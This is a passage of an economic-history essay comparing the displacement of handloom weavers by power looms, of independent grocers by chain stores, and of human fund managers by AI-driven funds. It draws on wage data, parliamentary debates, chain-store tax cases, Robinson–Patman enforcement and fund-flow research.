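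A buyer would have saved 18 per cent. The weaver's loss would have been much larger in proportion, because a manufacturer who had to match the lower price could do little to reduce the cost of yarn. A good hand weaver made just over two pieces a week, so if he bore the whole cut of 55 pence a piece, he lost nearly ten shillings a week.

Allen argues that the weavers' high pay prompted the development of the power loom. Had they earned only their old share of a labourer's wage, cloth would have cost 245 pence, and nobody could have run power looms at a profit until the looms were twice as fast. Someone would have had to fund years of development with no income from it. Allen cites the Ulster linen trade, where wages were low and weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s, although mills could have used power looms with minor changes. Manufacturers began to install power looms after the famine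 reduced the number of workers and wages rose. One region is limited evidence, and some of the delay in Ulster had technical causes. But if Allen is right, the best-paid trades attract the most effort to replace their workers.

### The series, and the disputes about it

Allen's estimates for the British cotton industry are:

| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
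|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | – | – | 37,000 |
| 1792 | – | – | 95,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 108,894 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | 249,627 | 43,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

The ratio of power-woven to hand-woven cloth grew by 22 to 26 per cent a year in every interval from 1820 to 1845, close to the constant rate the replicator equation predicts. Mills went from 1 per cent of the market to half in about 19 years. Total output nearly doubled between 1820 and 1832, so the number of hand weavers hardly changed even as their share of the cloth fell from 90 to 45 per cent. Anyone tracking only the number of hand weavers would have had almost no warning that they were losing the market.

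The early figures are rough. Allen derives many of them from the amount of cotton spun, assuming that each weaver used 300 pounds of yarn a year. S. J. Chapman, in *Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904), thought the number of handlooms rose in the 1820s. Politicians quoted far larger totals. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the MP John Maxwell sought an inquiry in 1834 on behalf of 500,000 weavers. These totals probably included weavers of silk, wool and linen.

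Historians also disagree about when the power loom became cheaper. G. N. von Tunzelmann calculated that hand weaving could still compete in one fairly coarse cloth in the mid-1830s, and that power looms became cheaper only when better steam engines cut the cost of power in the 1840s. John Lyons replied that von Tunzelmann had wrongly assumed one loom per mill worker instead of two. Allen's results are closer to Lyons's.

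Earnings are the hardest figures to establish. In the 1835 debate recorded in Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*, Maxwell cited a weaver who earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797 and 5s 6d in 1834, for longer hours. His wages had once bought 281 pounds of flour and by then bought 81. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* puts earnings at up to 23 shillings a week at the start of the nineteenth century and between 5 and 8 shillings in 1826.

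Weavers seeking help from Parliament had a reason to leave out other income, as the government commissioner Hickson complained at the time. Bythell adds that rates per piece are a poor guide to earnings, because some weavers made far more cloth than others. One MP claimed in 1835 that a weaver's whole family could earn about 25 shillings. A survey of Manchester weavers, recorded in Hansard for 1837, found 876 families with 1,740 looms, or about two each. At 5s 6d a loom, that would be 11 shillings per family. The petitioners chose the surveyors, and neither figure is neutral, but Bythell writes that historians are unanimous that the weavers' material condition deteriorated.

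Cloth became cheaper as power looms spread. Yarn was getting cheaper too, so only part of the saving came from weaving.

Handloom weavers' pay began to fall before power looms could have caused it. When 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813, mills wove about 1 per cent of the cloth. Cunningham writes in *The Industrial Revolution* that machinery cannot explain their distress. High pay had drawn too many people into the trade, which left weavers in a weak position when the mills arrived.

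### Why the trade took decades to vanish

Early power looms kept running when a thread broke, and a Glasgow mill fitted with the latest improvements lost money for years. In 1819 the cotton spinner John Kennedy still doubted whether the labour saved was worth the cost of power and machinery, since a mill owner had to keep the looms constantly at work. But a manufacturer who used hand weavers stopped giving out yarn when demand fell, and the weavers bore the cost of their idle looms.

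Weavers also kept their work by accepting lower pay, like the specialists in *Organizing Intelligence* whose pay falls as AI improves. Each pay cut raised the speed that a power loom needed to undercut them. This protected them only temporarily, because engineers kept making the looms faster, from 35 threads a minute in 1802 to about 100 in 1836 and 200 in 1860.

New people kept entering the trade because a handloom cost little and women, children and new arrivals from Ireland could learn plain weaving quickly. Weavers found it harder to leave. Maxwell told the Commons that other trades' unions kept them out for fear of lower wages and that farming already had too many workers.

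Power looms also could not weave some cloths. In 1834 Bolton, which made finer goods, had 7,000 to 8,000 hand weavers and only 1,466 power looms. An Oldham diarist, Rowbottom, described weavers in the 1820s turning to work that mills did not do, such as weaving two narrow pieces side by side and cutting them apart. Within a year, he wrote, factories were making everything that power looms could weave. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, it was still doubtful in 1840 whether machines would ever weave certain fabrics. By 1860 about 10,000 hand weavers were left.

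### The petitions and the refusals

Weavers asked Parliament several times for a legal minimum rate of pay. A Commons committee unanimously rejected the idea in 1808 as wrong in principle and impossible to apply. Another refused in 1811, objecting that controls would tie workmen to a trade that might no longer need them, and that public money would raise unlimited expectations and upset the balance of employment between trades (Hansard, *On Petition of Several Weavers*). In 1813 Parliament repealed the old law on wage regulation, a law the weavers had been asking it to enforce (*The Industrial Revolution*).

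Maxwell's committee sat in 1834 and 1835 and filled three volumes with evidence. It voted 15 to 10 for a bill, drafted by the mill owner and MP John Fielden, that would have let local boards set weavers' pay. The Commons voted 129 to 41 against letting Maxwell introduce it.

The opponents' best arguments were practical. John Bowring, an MP with many weavers among his constituents, said that if the legal rate was ten shillings, a starving man offered only nine would accept. He said an agreed table of rates in Coventry had not lasted a week. Joseph Hume pointed out that Parliament might force employers to pay 6s 6d instead of 5s 6d, but could not force the public to pay the difference. Bowring also predicted that a minimum would push capital out of hand weaving and into power looms. Allen's cost figures support this prediction, since more expensive hand-woven cloth would have made slower power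 looms profitable.

The bill's opponents were less convincing on principle. Bowring held that a man must be free to sell his labour on his own terms. One supporter of the bill replied that the House already kept up the price of corn for landowners. Another, William Gillon, noted that Parliament had voted £20 million to West Indian proprietors when it abolished slavery, and asked for the same for the weavers. A grant would not have raised the price of their cloth, so it avoided the practical objections to a minimum wage.

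A royal commission inquired again between 1837 and 1841, and one of its members concluded that the weaver's best friends were those who would help him move to other work. The Select Committee on Emigration (1827), whose report is reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, had already considered helping people move abroad. Bowring wanted hand weavers to take jobs in the power-loom mills, where he said many had become better off. But mill owners mostly wanted women and young people, which left older men with few alternatives.

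### Who chose the power loom

Buyers did prefer power-loom cloth. According to Chapman, the machine struck each thread with the same force, so its weave was more even, and dishonest manufacturers stamped hand-woven cloth "power-loom" to sell it. The "Human Authored" mark on books is based on the opposite expectation, that buyers will value human work more.

But buyers chose only among cloths at different prices. Manufacturers and mill owners chose how to make them, sometimes for reasons that buyers never saw. *The Industrial Revolution* explains that a mill owner might accept a higher cost for power-woven cloth because he could be sure when it would be ready. A shopper who wanted to keep a weaver in work could not have found out who had made her cloth, and the false stamps would have misled her if she had tried. Much of the cloth also went abroad, to buyers who had no connection with Lancashire.

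Manufacturers had less freedom to set wages than it appeared, because any who paid more lost orders to those who paid less. In 1808 most of the smaller manufacturers in Blackburn petitioned for a legal minimum wage, according to evidence quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*. Gillon told the Commons in 1835 that respectable employers had lost money on their stock when rivals cut wages and sold at the lowest price. In evidence reprinted in *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands*, a Paisley manufacturer in the trimming trade, where masters and men had agreed on a table of rates, said that the table prevented disputes and that he would be sorry to lose it.

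The switch to power looms was therefore only partly "consumer-driven." Buyers favored sellers of cheap, uniform cloth, which gave mill owners a reason to buy power looms. But employers made the choice between weavers and machines, and some would have preferred a rule that spared them from making it. Small shopkeepers in America later sought similar protection from cheaper rivals, with more success.

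### The part that force played

The state did not force anyone to buy power-woven cloth, but it restricted how weavers could respond. In 1813 it was a crime to organise a strike on the scale of the weavers', and the authorities jailed strikers. In April 1826, during a slump that left perhaps half to three-quarters of east Lancashire's handloom weavers with little or no work, crowds went from mill to mill for four days breaking power looms. The Open University emphasises their discipline, since they set out to destroy only the looms. Soldiers fired on one crowd at Chatterton and killed several people, and courts sent others to prison or to Australia.

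It is hard to say how much the soldiers mattered. In the 1790s someone burned down a Manchester mill that used Cartwright's looms, but Chapman doubts that the owners lost much, because the looms hardly worked. By 1826 looms were profitable, and owners who expected crowds to wreck them without being punished would have bought fewer and might have built elsewhere. Hume claimed that workers in Macclesfield had destroyed new machinery and driven the trade away. Without soldiers, the change would probably have been slower and more uneven, but stopping it for good would have required resistance in every cloth-making district at once.

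### Who gained, and when

Buyers gained soonest, in Britain and abroad. Mill owners gained less than one might expect. Allen cites a return on capital of about 13 per cent in cotton during the Industrial Revolution, close to the 14 per cent that wool firms earned in the 1850s. This suggests that competition made mills pass much of the saving on to buyers. Women gained factory jobs, which paid weavers about 11 shillings a week in 1818.

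Some of the heaviest losses were outside Britain. Bowring told the Commons that the United States had bought nearly 800,000 pieces of Indian cotton cloth in 1800 and fewer than 4,000 in 1830, and that many weavers in Dacca had died of hunger. He blamed the power loom, but mills wove almost none of Britain's cloth before 1812, so Lancashire's hand weavers, working with cheap machine-spun yarn, must have taken some of that trade.

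British workers in general had to wait until around the 1840s for real wages to rise, according to Allen, who thinks that new, more productive jobs probably caused the increase. Building labourers did better than most throughout, and by the middle of the century they earned three to four times as much as the remaining hand weavers. A man who took up weaving at 20 in 1810, when it paid well, was 55 by 1845, so the better jobs came too late for him, though in time for his children.

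## Chain stores and the laws passed against them

In the 1920s, American grocers were losing trade to chains, companies that owned many shops and ran them all in the same way. Unlike the hand weavers, the grocers knew their customers and could vote. People ran the chains, as they had run the mills, so the chains' success does not show how buyers would regard AI-run firms. But the grocers asked shoppers for loyalty and then voters for protection, and the results of both appeals are on record.

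### How the chains undersold the corner grocer

The largest chain was the Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Company, or A&P, which dated from 1859. *The Anti-Chain Store Movement in the United States, 1927-1940* (Harper, 1981) describes how the grocery chains turned to a new kind of "economy store" from about 1913. Traditional grocers sold on credit and delivered to the door. Economy stores were plain shops with a narrow range of fast-selling goods, where customers paid cash and carried their shopping home. Manufacturers were also starting to advertise packaged brands nationally, so shoppers could compare two shops' prices for the same tin.

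Independent grocers usually bought through wholesalers. The big chains bought from manufacturers, ran their own warehouses and demanded discounts for large orders. Harper thinks their advantage came from doing each job slightly more efficiently. For example, a manufacturer might sell a packet of coffee to a wholesaler for 20 cents. The wholesaler adds 2 cents and the grocer adds 5 to cover credit, delivery and his living, so the customer pays 27 cents. If a chain gets the packet for 19.5 cents, spends 1 cent on warehousing and needs 3.5 cents to run the shop, it can charge 24 cents. The three savings, none larger than 1.5 cents, cut the customer's price by 11 per cent.

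A&P grew from 3,799 shops in 1918 to 14,034 in 1925. Many grocers thought the economy store was a passing craze, because Americans were too fond of service.

### Why the chains stopped gaining

Chains made about 4 per cent of American retail sales in 1921 and 16 per cent in 1927, according to an estimate in a Senate resolution that Harper quotes. The ratio of chain sales to all other retail sales grew by about 29 per cent a year, slightly faster than the same ratio for power-woven cloth. At that rate, chains would have made half of all retail sales by about 1934. Some commentators declared that independent shopkeepers were finished.

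Instead, their share peaked at about a quarter. Harper reprints these Department of Commerce figures for chains:

| Year | Share of all retail sales | Share of food sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 21.5% | 31.7% |
| 1933 | 27.0% | 38.3% |
| 1935 | 24.5% | 34.9% |
| 1937 | 22.4% | 32.7% |
| 1939 | 22.8% | 32.9% |
| 1948 | 21.4% | 34.0% |

The chains had used up most of the good sites. They were also reluctant to close weak shops, whose losses fell on the whole company, whereas the failure of one independent did not affect the finances of others. Independents also copied the chains. The Independent Grocers' Alliance, founded in 1926, bought in bulk for its members and sent advisers to modernise their shops. By 1939 about 81,000 grocers belonged to "voluntary chains" of this kind. Other independents survived by opening late, serving immigrant neighbourhoods or relying on unpaid family labour.

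In the early 1930s independent operators also opened the first big supermarkets in eastern cities, often in abandoned warehouses, and undercut the chains. Taxes, trade unions and the economic recovery that began in 1933 also hurt the chains. Harper doesn't try to measure each cause's effect separately.

The grocers in a voluntary chain still chose their own stock and prices, which often annoyed the chain's managers. An accountant who bought AI tools through a similar alliance could also stay in charge, as long as the tools did not set the fees.

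### From loyalty to taxes

The independents began by asking shoppers to stay away from the chains. Their best-known campaigner was W. K. Henderson, a radio station owner in Shreveport, Louisiana, who drew several thousand delegates to a convention in 1930. Some supporters came to suspect that he was making money from the cause, and trade unionists objected to his treatment of unions at his foundry. More fundamentally, most opponents of the chains seem to have recognised that they could not persuade people to avoid the cheapest shops during a slump, according to the Corporate Research Project's *Fighting Chains Stores Past and Present*.

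Opponents of chain stores had a better case to put to legislators, most of whom had independent shopkeepers in their districts. Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis thought that chains were destroying small towns and that their concentrated wealth threatened democratic citizenship, an argument that *The Anti-Chain Store Movement, Localist Ideology* revives. Between 1927 and 1941, 28 states taxed chains, usually by charging a licence fee for each shop that rose with the number of shops the company owned.

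The chains sued, and the Supreme Court upheld Indiana's licence fees by one vote in 1931. In 1935 it struck down a Kentucky tax whose rate rose with a shop's sales, because it applied to any large retailer, chain or not. That year it also allowed West Virginia to charge fees high enough to drive some chains out. The Court rejected Iowa's tax on chains' sales in 1936 without giving reasons, but in 1937 it let Louisiana set its fees by the number of shops a chain owned anywhere in the country. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that a state could forbid a business it considered harmful to the public.

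By then a state could tax chains out of existence by basing the fee on the number of shops, but according to Harper, no severely restrictive tax ever came into effect.

### The California referendum

California's legislature passed a chain tax in 1935. It set an annual fee of $1 for a single shop, rising to $500 for each shop over nine in a chain. Safeway, with 1,336 shops in the state, would have owed more than $660,000 a year. The chains collected enough signatures to put the law to a popular vote in November 1936, as Proposition 22.

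The chains hired a public relations firm, which adopted the slogan "22 Is A Tax On You". Its advertisements blamed the tax on greedy wholesalers and did not attack small grocers. They also showed "Grandma" See, an 82-year-old widow who had started a sweet business at 65 and now had 30 shops. When California's peach growers faced a glut that spring, grocery chains across the country bought the surplus at a good price and promoted it heavily. Small farming counties later voted most strongly against the tax. The chains spent $1,137,876 and their opponents spent $771,477.

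In August, a poll for the chains found 42 per cent of Californians in favour of the tax, 28 per cent against and 30 per cent undecided. The final vote was 1,067,443 in favour (43.8 per cent) and 1,369,778 against (56.2 per cent), according to UC Law SF's *Retail Store License* (1936). If the poll was accurate and nobody who had decided changed their mind, nearly all the undecided voters voted against the tax.

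San Francisco was the only county to support it. In 1929, grocers with a single shop had made 63 per cent of grocery sales there, compared with 33 per cent in Oakland, across the bay. Support for protecting independent grocers was therefore strongest in a city where many people still bought from them. San Francisco's grocers were also unusually well organised and held marches before the vote, so shopping habits may explain only part of the result.

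The chains had lost referendums in Portland, Oregon, in 1932 and in Colorado in 1934. Harper believes they would have lost in California too if the vote had come in 1934, when the Depression had made radical movements popular. Even in August 1936, a national poll found majorities for special taxes on chains in every region, from 61 per cent on the Pacific coast to 70 per cent in the South and the central states. Voters who had heard little about the cost supported such taxes, but a year of advertising about it was enough to defeat the tax in California.

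### Protection with a less visible price

In 1938 Wright Patman, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed a federal tax on chain stores that went further than the states had. His bill would have charged chains up to $1,000 a shop and multiplied the total by the number of states in which they traded. A large chain in ten states could have owed $10,000 for each additional shop. About 75 members of the House backed the bill, which opponents called the "death sentence", but it failed after hearings in 1940.

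Laws that raised prices less openly did better. "Fair trade" laws let a manufacturer set a minimum retail price for its brand. In California, a price agreement signed by one shop bound all the others. By July 1936, California's druggists had fixed prices for more than 2,000 products at an average margin of nearly 36%. In 1937 alone, 28 states passed fair trade laws.

The chains did little to resist these laws, since a guaranteed margin suited them too. Shoppers paid through higher prices rather than taxes, and in most states they did not get to vote on the laws. The federal exemption that the laws relied on lasted until 1975.

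### What the Robinson–Patman Act forbids

The most durable law of the period was the Robinson–Patman Act of 1936, which Patman also sponsored. It bars a seller from charging competing shops different prices for goods of the same grade and quality if the difference may harm competition. It also bans disguised discounts, such as commission paid to a buyer's own staff or advertising money that smaller shops cannot get on similar terms. A buyer who knowingly obtains an unlawful discount also breaks the law.

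Suppose a soap maker charges a chain 18 cents a bar and a nearby grocer 20. If supplying the chain by the lorryload saves 1 cent a bar, that saving justifies half the gap. The seller can justify the rest by showing that it was matching a rival's offer in good faith, that it was clearing stock that was losing value, or that the grocer knew of the discount and could realistically have earned it. Since the Supreme Court's 1948 *Morton Salt* decision, courts have been able to infer harm to competition from a substantial price gap that lasts a significant time, according to Jones Day's *Robinson–Patman Revival, Limited Roadmap* (2026).

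The Act at first reduced the allowances A&P received from suppliers, from $11.2 million in 1935 to $4.3 million in 1938, but they recovered to $7.6 million by 1940. Even the 1935 figure was only about 1 per cent of A&P's 1929 sales, and the Act did not affect what the company saved through its own warehouses and cheaper shops. The Act also cut the allowances of small grocers' buying groups, dozens of which closed.

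A law of this kind would probably do little to hinder AI-run firms, because their advantage over human-run firms would come mostly from their own lower costs. The Act also covers only goods, not services, so it probably wouldn't stop a computing company from giving a large AI-run firm a better rate than a small practice.

### Why enforcement faded, and the cases of 2024 to 2026

Critics argued that the Act raised prices for shoppers. A chain may pass a discount on to its customers, and a manufacturer that has to offer everyone the same price may offer no discounts at all. The Justice Department took this view in a 1977 report. After 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, stopped bringing cases because it thought the law conflicted with judging business conduct by its effect on consumers, according to The Legal 500's *FTC Settles With Southern Glazer’s And Closes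 Gildan Investigation* (2026). ITIF's *The Process of Creative Destruction, Illustrated* (2022) likewise rejects protecting small shops at consumers' expense.

In December 2024 the FTC sued Southern Glazer's, the largest wine and spirits distributor in the United States. The agency alleged that independent shops paid 12 to 67 per cent more for the same bottles than large chains in the same area, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Settles First Federal Price Discrimination Case in Decades*. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against suing. He became chairman in January 2025 and let the case continue after a judge refused to dismiss it.

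The FTC and Southern Glazer's filed a proposed settlement on 2 October 2026. It would limit, for six years, how much more Southern Glazer's could charge a small retailer than any of its five largest chain customers nearby. According to Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Southern Settlement Offers Insights Into Its RPA Enforcement Approach*, the permitted gap is the sum of three amounts: the difference in the cost of serving the two shops, 2.5 per cent of the chain's price, and any difference in support from the drinks makers. If a chain paid $20 a bottle, serving the small shop cost 60 cents more and the maker's support differed by 40 cents, Southern Glazer's could charge the small shop up to $21.50.

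Southern Glazer's denies breaking the law and does not expect to change its pricing much, according to Boston 25 News' *FTC settles with Southern Glazer's*. Ferguson has said the FTC's investigation found serious weaknesses in its evidence and only modest harm.

In its other case, the FTC sued PepsiCo in January 2025, three days before the change of president, for allegedly giving one large retailer better promotional payments than that retailer's competitors received. The agency dropped the suit four months later but kept the option to sue again. Ferguson (2025) had objected from the start that the agency had no evidence of unequal treatment. The American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC Abandons Price Discrimination Case Against PepsiCo, Tells Main Street Businesses* (2025) called the dismissal a slap in the face to shoppers and small businesses.

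Lawyers disagree about what the FTC will do next. Dechert's *FTC Secures First Robinson-Patman Act Enforcement Action In A Generation* (2026) reports that Ferguson still regards the Act as good law, and that the other commissioner, Mark Meador, would prefer cases about food. K&L Gates' *Has The FTC’s Robinson-Patman Act Enforcement Party Ended?* (December 2026) judged the agency more likely to be winding down its cases than starting a campaign. Small shops that lose sales through price discrimination can still sue on their own.

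### What shoppers gained and towns lost

The best evidence on large retailers is about Walmart. The economist Emek Basker studied prices in American cities between 1982 and 2002 and found that the prices of everyday products such as shampoo and detergent fell by 1.5 to 3 per cent soon after Walmart arrived. The long-run fall was about four times as large.

Jerry Hausman and Ephraim Leibtag estimated in 2007 that access to Walmart and similar stores was worth about 25 per cent of a household's food spending. Most of the benefit came from being able to shop there, and about a fifth came from lower prices at competing shops. Households with incomes under $10,000 gained almost 30 per cent, and those above $100,000 about 20 per cent. But in 2020 Peter Arcidiacono and colleagues found that supermarkets within a mile of a new Walmart supercentre lost 16 per cent of their revenue but did not cut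 their prices. If they are right, people who never shopped at Walmart gained little.

Panle Jia calculated in 2008 that Walmart's expansion explained 40 to 50 per cent of the net fall in the number of small discount shops over about a decade from the late 1980s. Basker found that a new Walmart added about 100 retail jobs to a county, but half of that gain disappeared within five years as other shops shrank or closed.

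Newer studies find wider losses. Justin Wiltshire compared counties that got a Walmart supercentre with counties where local opposition had blocked one, and found that total employment was about 3 per cent lower after five years in the counties that got one. He thinks Walmart gained enough power as an employer and a buyer to hold down local wages and squeeze suppliers. Lukas Lehner, Zachary Parolin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that household income was about 6 per cent (roughly $5,000 a year) lower in the decade after a supercentre opened.

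By Hausman and Leibtag's estimate, a household that spends $6,000 a year on food would gain about $1,500, so on these figures the average household lost overall. The comparison is rough because it leaves out savings on everything except food, and because Walmart did not choose its sites at random. The gains and losses also went to different people. A pensioner got cheaper groceries and had no wage to lose, while a young worker without a degree could lose far more than he saved.

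### Whom voters will protect

People have been more willing to keep a large shop out than to tax one they already use. Paul Ingram, Lori Yue and Hayagreeva Rao counted 1,599 proposals for new Walmart stores between 1998 and 2005. Residents protested against 563 of them and succeeded about 65 per cent of the time, stopping nearly a quarter of all the proposals. Some protesters were worried about traffic or unions rather than shopkeepers. Protesters were also turning down savings they had never had, whereas Californians in 1936 had been shopping at chains for years.

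The results in Portland and Colorado suggest that people who bought from chains sometimes voted to tax them. That support was strongest where many voters were still customers of the shops they were protecting, and weakest when the cost was obvious and the cheaper shops were already familiar. The accountancy partners would therefore do better to ask for a protective law while they still had most of their 200 clients than after the AI-run practice had taken them.

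## How fund flows and index funds direct capital

Most savers hand their money to a fund and rarely see the firms it reaches. The fourth step of the argument, in which investors move capital to the firms that are gaining, therefore depends on how savers choose funds and what the funds do with the money. It also depends on venture capital and buyout investors, who put money directly into particular firms.

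### How savers reward past returns

Fund flows are the money that investors add to or withdraw from investment funds. Researchers measure them by subtracting investment gains from the change in a fund's assets. Suppose a fund starts the year with £100 million, earns 10 per cent and ends with £125 million. Investment gains account for £10 million of the increase, so the net flow is £15 million, or 15 per cent of the starting assets.

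Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, applied this measure to 690 American share funds between 1971 and 1990. Each year they ranked every fund against others with the same objective, such as long-term growth, and looked at its net flow the following year. Savers strongly favoured the best funds. Other things being equal, their estimates imply that the top fund grew by about 33 percentage points more than one at the 80th percentile, which grew by only about 10 points more than one at the 20th. Within the bottom fifth, rank made no measurable difference.

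A database that leaves out closed funds could hide how much money savers pulled out of the worst ones. Sirri and Tufano checked this for 1987 to 1990, years for which they also had records of 58 funds that had closed. They treated each closure as if savers had withdrawn all their money, and still found that savers responded only weakly to poor results.

The effort of searching may explain some of this behaviour. The average account in 1994 held about $17,300, close to the price of a new car, and people choose funds much as they choose cars, relying on brands, advertising and magazine ratings. Funds with more press coverage grew faster, as did those belonging to large fund companies. Savers also responded to lower fees, but raising fees did not noticeably reduce the money a fund attracted.

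This uneven response gives managers a reason to gamble. When a manager who is behind in September takes a big risk, few savers will leave if it fails, but many will arrive if it succeeds. Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how flows responded to returns between 1982 and 1992, then compared funds' holdings in September and December of the same year. They found that managers changed their risk in line with this incentive. According to *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives*, however, poor performers took more risk late in the year only until 2000.

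An AI-managed fund with one excellent year could attract a lot of money, while mediocre funds run by people would keep most of theirs. Human managers as a group would therefore lose market share well before they lost many clients. Investors might also reward the AI system for luck. *Which factors matter to investors?* shows that they treat gains from a fund's industry, or from the size of the companies it holds, as evidence of the manager's skill, so they would credit an AI system with skill if it happened to hold technology shares during a boom.

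### Why a skilled manager's extra return disappears

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, show that investors can be rational to chase past returns even though winning funds seldom keep winning. In their model, some managers are better than others, but a manager finds it harder to beat the market as her fund grows, because large trades move prices against her and she runs out of good ideas.

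Suppose savers expect a manager to beat the market by 6.5 per cent a year before costs, and she charges a fee of 1.5 per cent. Both are figures that Berk and Green use. Suppose also that trading costs rise by 0.5 per cent of the fund for every £100 million she manages, a figure chosen here for illustration. In the simplest version of the model, savers can then expect the following:

| Size of fund | Gain over the market before costs | Trading costs | Fee | Extra return to savers |
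|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 6.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| £500 million | 6.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| £1,000 million | 6.5% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| £1,200 million | 6.5% | 6.0% | 1.5% | −1.0% |

Savers add money while the last column is positive and withdraw it when the column is negative, so the fund settles at £1,000 million. At that size, savers expect to do no better than the market, and the manager collects the whole value of her skill as £15 million a year in fees.

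Now suppose that the fund beats the market by 20 per cent in its first year. Savers cannot tell how much of this was luck, so they raise their estimate of her skill by only part of it. In the model they raise it by

r × ω / (γ + tω)

where r is the fund's extra return, t is its age in years, ω measures how steady returns are and γ measures how sure savers were at the start. With Berk and Green's values of 25 for ω and 277 for γ, the estimate rises by 1.7 points, to about 8.2 per cent. Money flows in until the fund reaches about £1,330 million. Her fees rise to £20 million, and the extra return that savers can expect is back to zero. After ten years savers know more about a fund, so the same result would have added only about £190 million.

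In this version a 20 per cent loss shrinks the fund by as much as a 20 per cent gain enlarges it, which does not match what Sirri and Tufano found. Berk and Green's fuller version, in which managers put part of a large fund into an index, comes closer because flows respond more than proportionately to very good years. They estimate that about 80 per cent of managers could beat their fee on the first dollar they manage. But they chose the distribution of skill by eye to fit the survival and flows of real funds, so the estimate shows only that widespread skill is compatible with the evidence. Naive savers would also chase returns, and those who mistake an industry's boom for skill do not behave as the model assumes.

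In Berk and Green's model, a better AI manager would end up with a larger fund, but its savers could expect no higher returns than a human manager's savers, who would therefore have no reason to leave her. Her fund would shrink only if the AI system's trading used up the opportunities she relied on. If her gain before costs fell from 6.5 to 4 per cent, her fund would halve to £500 million. In the model's calibration, managers close their funds when savers' estimate of this gain falls below 3 per cent.

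A skilled human manager keeps the value of her skill because it is scarce. If several fund companies could rent equally good AI systems, they would have to compete on fees, as the AI-run accountancy practices did. Savers would then keep more of the gain, which would give them a reason to switch to AI-run funds.

### Whether AI-managed funds have earned more

AI-powered mutual funds beat similar funds run by people, partly because they traded more cheaply, but did not beat the market, according to the abstract of a study by Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren in Marginal Revolution's *Do AI-powered mutual funds outperform the market?* (2021). In mid-2023, The Daily Upside's *AI-Run ETFs Keep Missing the Mark* reported on 13 exchange-traded funds (ETFs) in which people set the strategy and AI systems chose the investments. Almost all were behind the market that year. Investors had withdrawn more than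 $300 million from them since the start of 2022, leaving about $670 million.

Hedge funds, which serve institutions and wealthy people, provide a longer record. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, identified funds whose strategy descriptions mention using AI to predict prices and generate trades. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) reports that these funds earned about 0.5 percentage points a month more than other hedge funds before 2017, or roughly 6 percentage points a year. Since then their advantage has been too small to distinguish from zero, even for early adopters. Hedge funds normally report returns after fees, so the comparison probably accounts for fees.

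Berk and Green's model predicts that AI-driven funds' advantage would decline if money poured in, but they attracted little. They managed about $12 billion in 2024, a little over 1 per cent of the assets of American hedge funds. Their share grew most from 2021, after the advantage had gone, and Chen and colleagues found no sign that investors gave a fund more money merely because it disclosed that it used AI. The advantage may have disappeared because other funds used similar methods without advertising them.

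Too many AI systems making the same trades could also have eroded the gains, but NBER reports that returns were less correlated among AI-driven funds than among other funds, with average correlations of 0.021 and 0.124 respectively. However, an earlier draft of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* found that AI funds' returns moved together more than those of other funds, so the result seems to depend on how the funds are defined or compared.

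The table compares two funds run by Bridgewater Associates, a large American hedge fund company. AIA Macro, launched in late 2023, bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. Pure Alpha, the firm's flagship fund, has human investment chiefs who also rely heavily on computer models. The 2025 returns come from NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* (2026), and the 2026 returns come from Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*. The table also includes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, without dividends.

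| | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Macro | 11% | 16.4% | 29% |
| Pure Alpha | 34% | 18.4% | 59% |
| S&P 500 | 16% | 11.5% | 30% |

The AI-managed fund roughly matched the index, while the flagship returned about twice as much. But unnamed sources supplied the funds' returns, and it is unclear whether those are after fees. Macro funds also trade bonds, currencies and commodities, so an index of shares is a poor benchmark for them. Two good years are also weak evidence of skill, since Pure Alpha returned less than 3 per cent a year between 2012 and 2024. AIA Macro had a little over $4.5 billion of Bridgewater's $102 billion in September 2026. The sizes of the two funds don't show which one investors preferred, because Bridgewater had turned new money away from Pure Alpha.

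The stronger evidence of gains from AI comes from funds where people still make the decisions. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, measured how closely hedge funds' trades followed signals that ChatGPT could have extracted from companies' conference calls. They estimate that about 60 per cent of hedge fund companies used generative AI by 2024, and that heavier users earned 2 to 4 per cent a year more than lighter users after adjusting for risk. The funds that gained tended to be large, old and already staffed with AI specialists. Investment companies other than hedge funds gained nothing, although they could use the same chatbot.

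Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion about mutual funds in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, which compares the funds' trades with those a machine-learning model would have made. They found that managers who could combine machine learning with human expertise kept their advantage over long periods. For now, then, other managers with better software are a greater threat to a human manager than AI-managed funds are.

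One back-test, which applies a strategy to past prices to see what it would have earned, suggests that this could change. In *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026), a team of AI agents achieved a Sharpe ratio (the return above cash divided by the volatility) of up to 1.09. When the researchers added human analysts' judgements, the best ratio fell to 0.11, below the market's.

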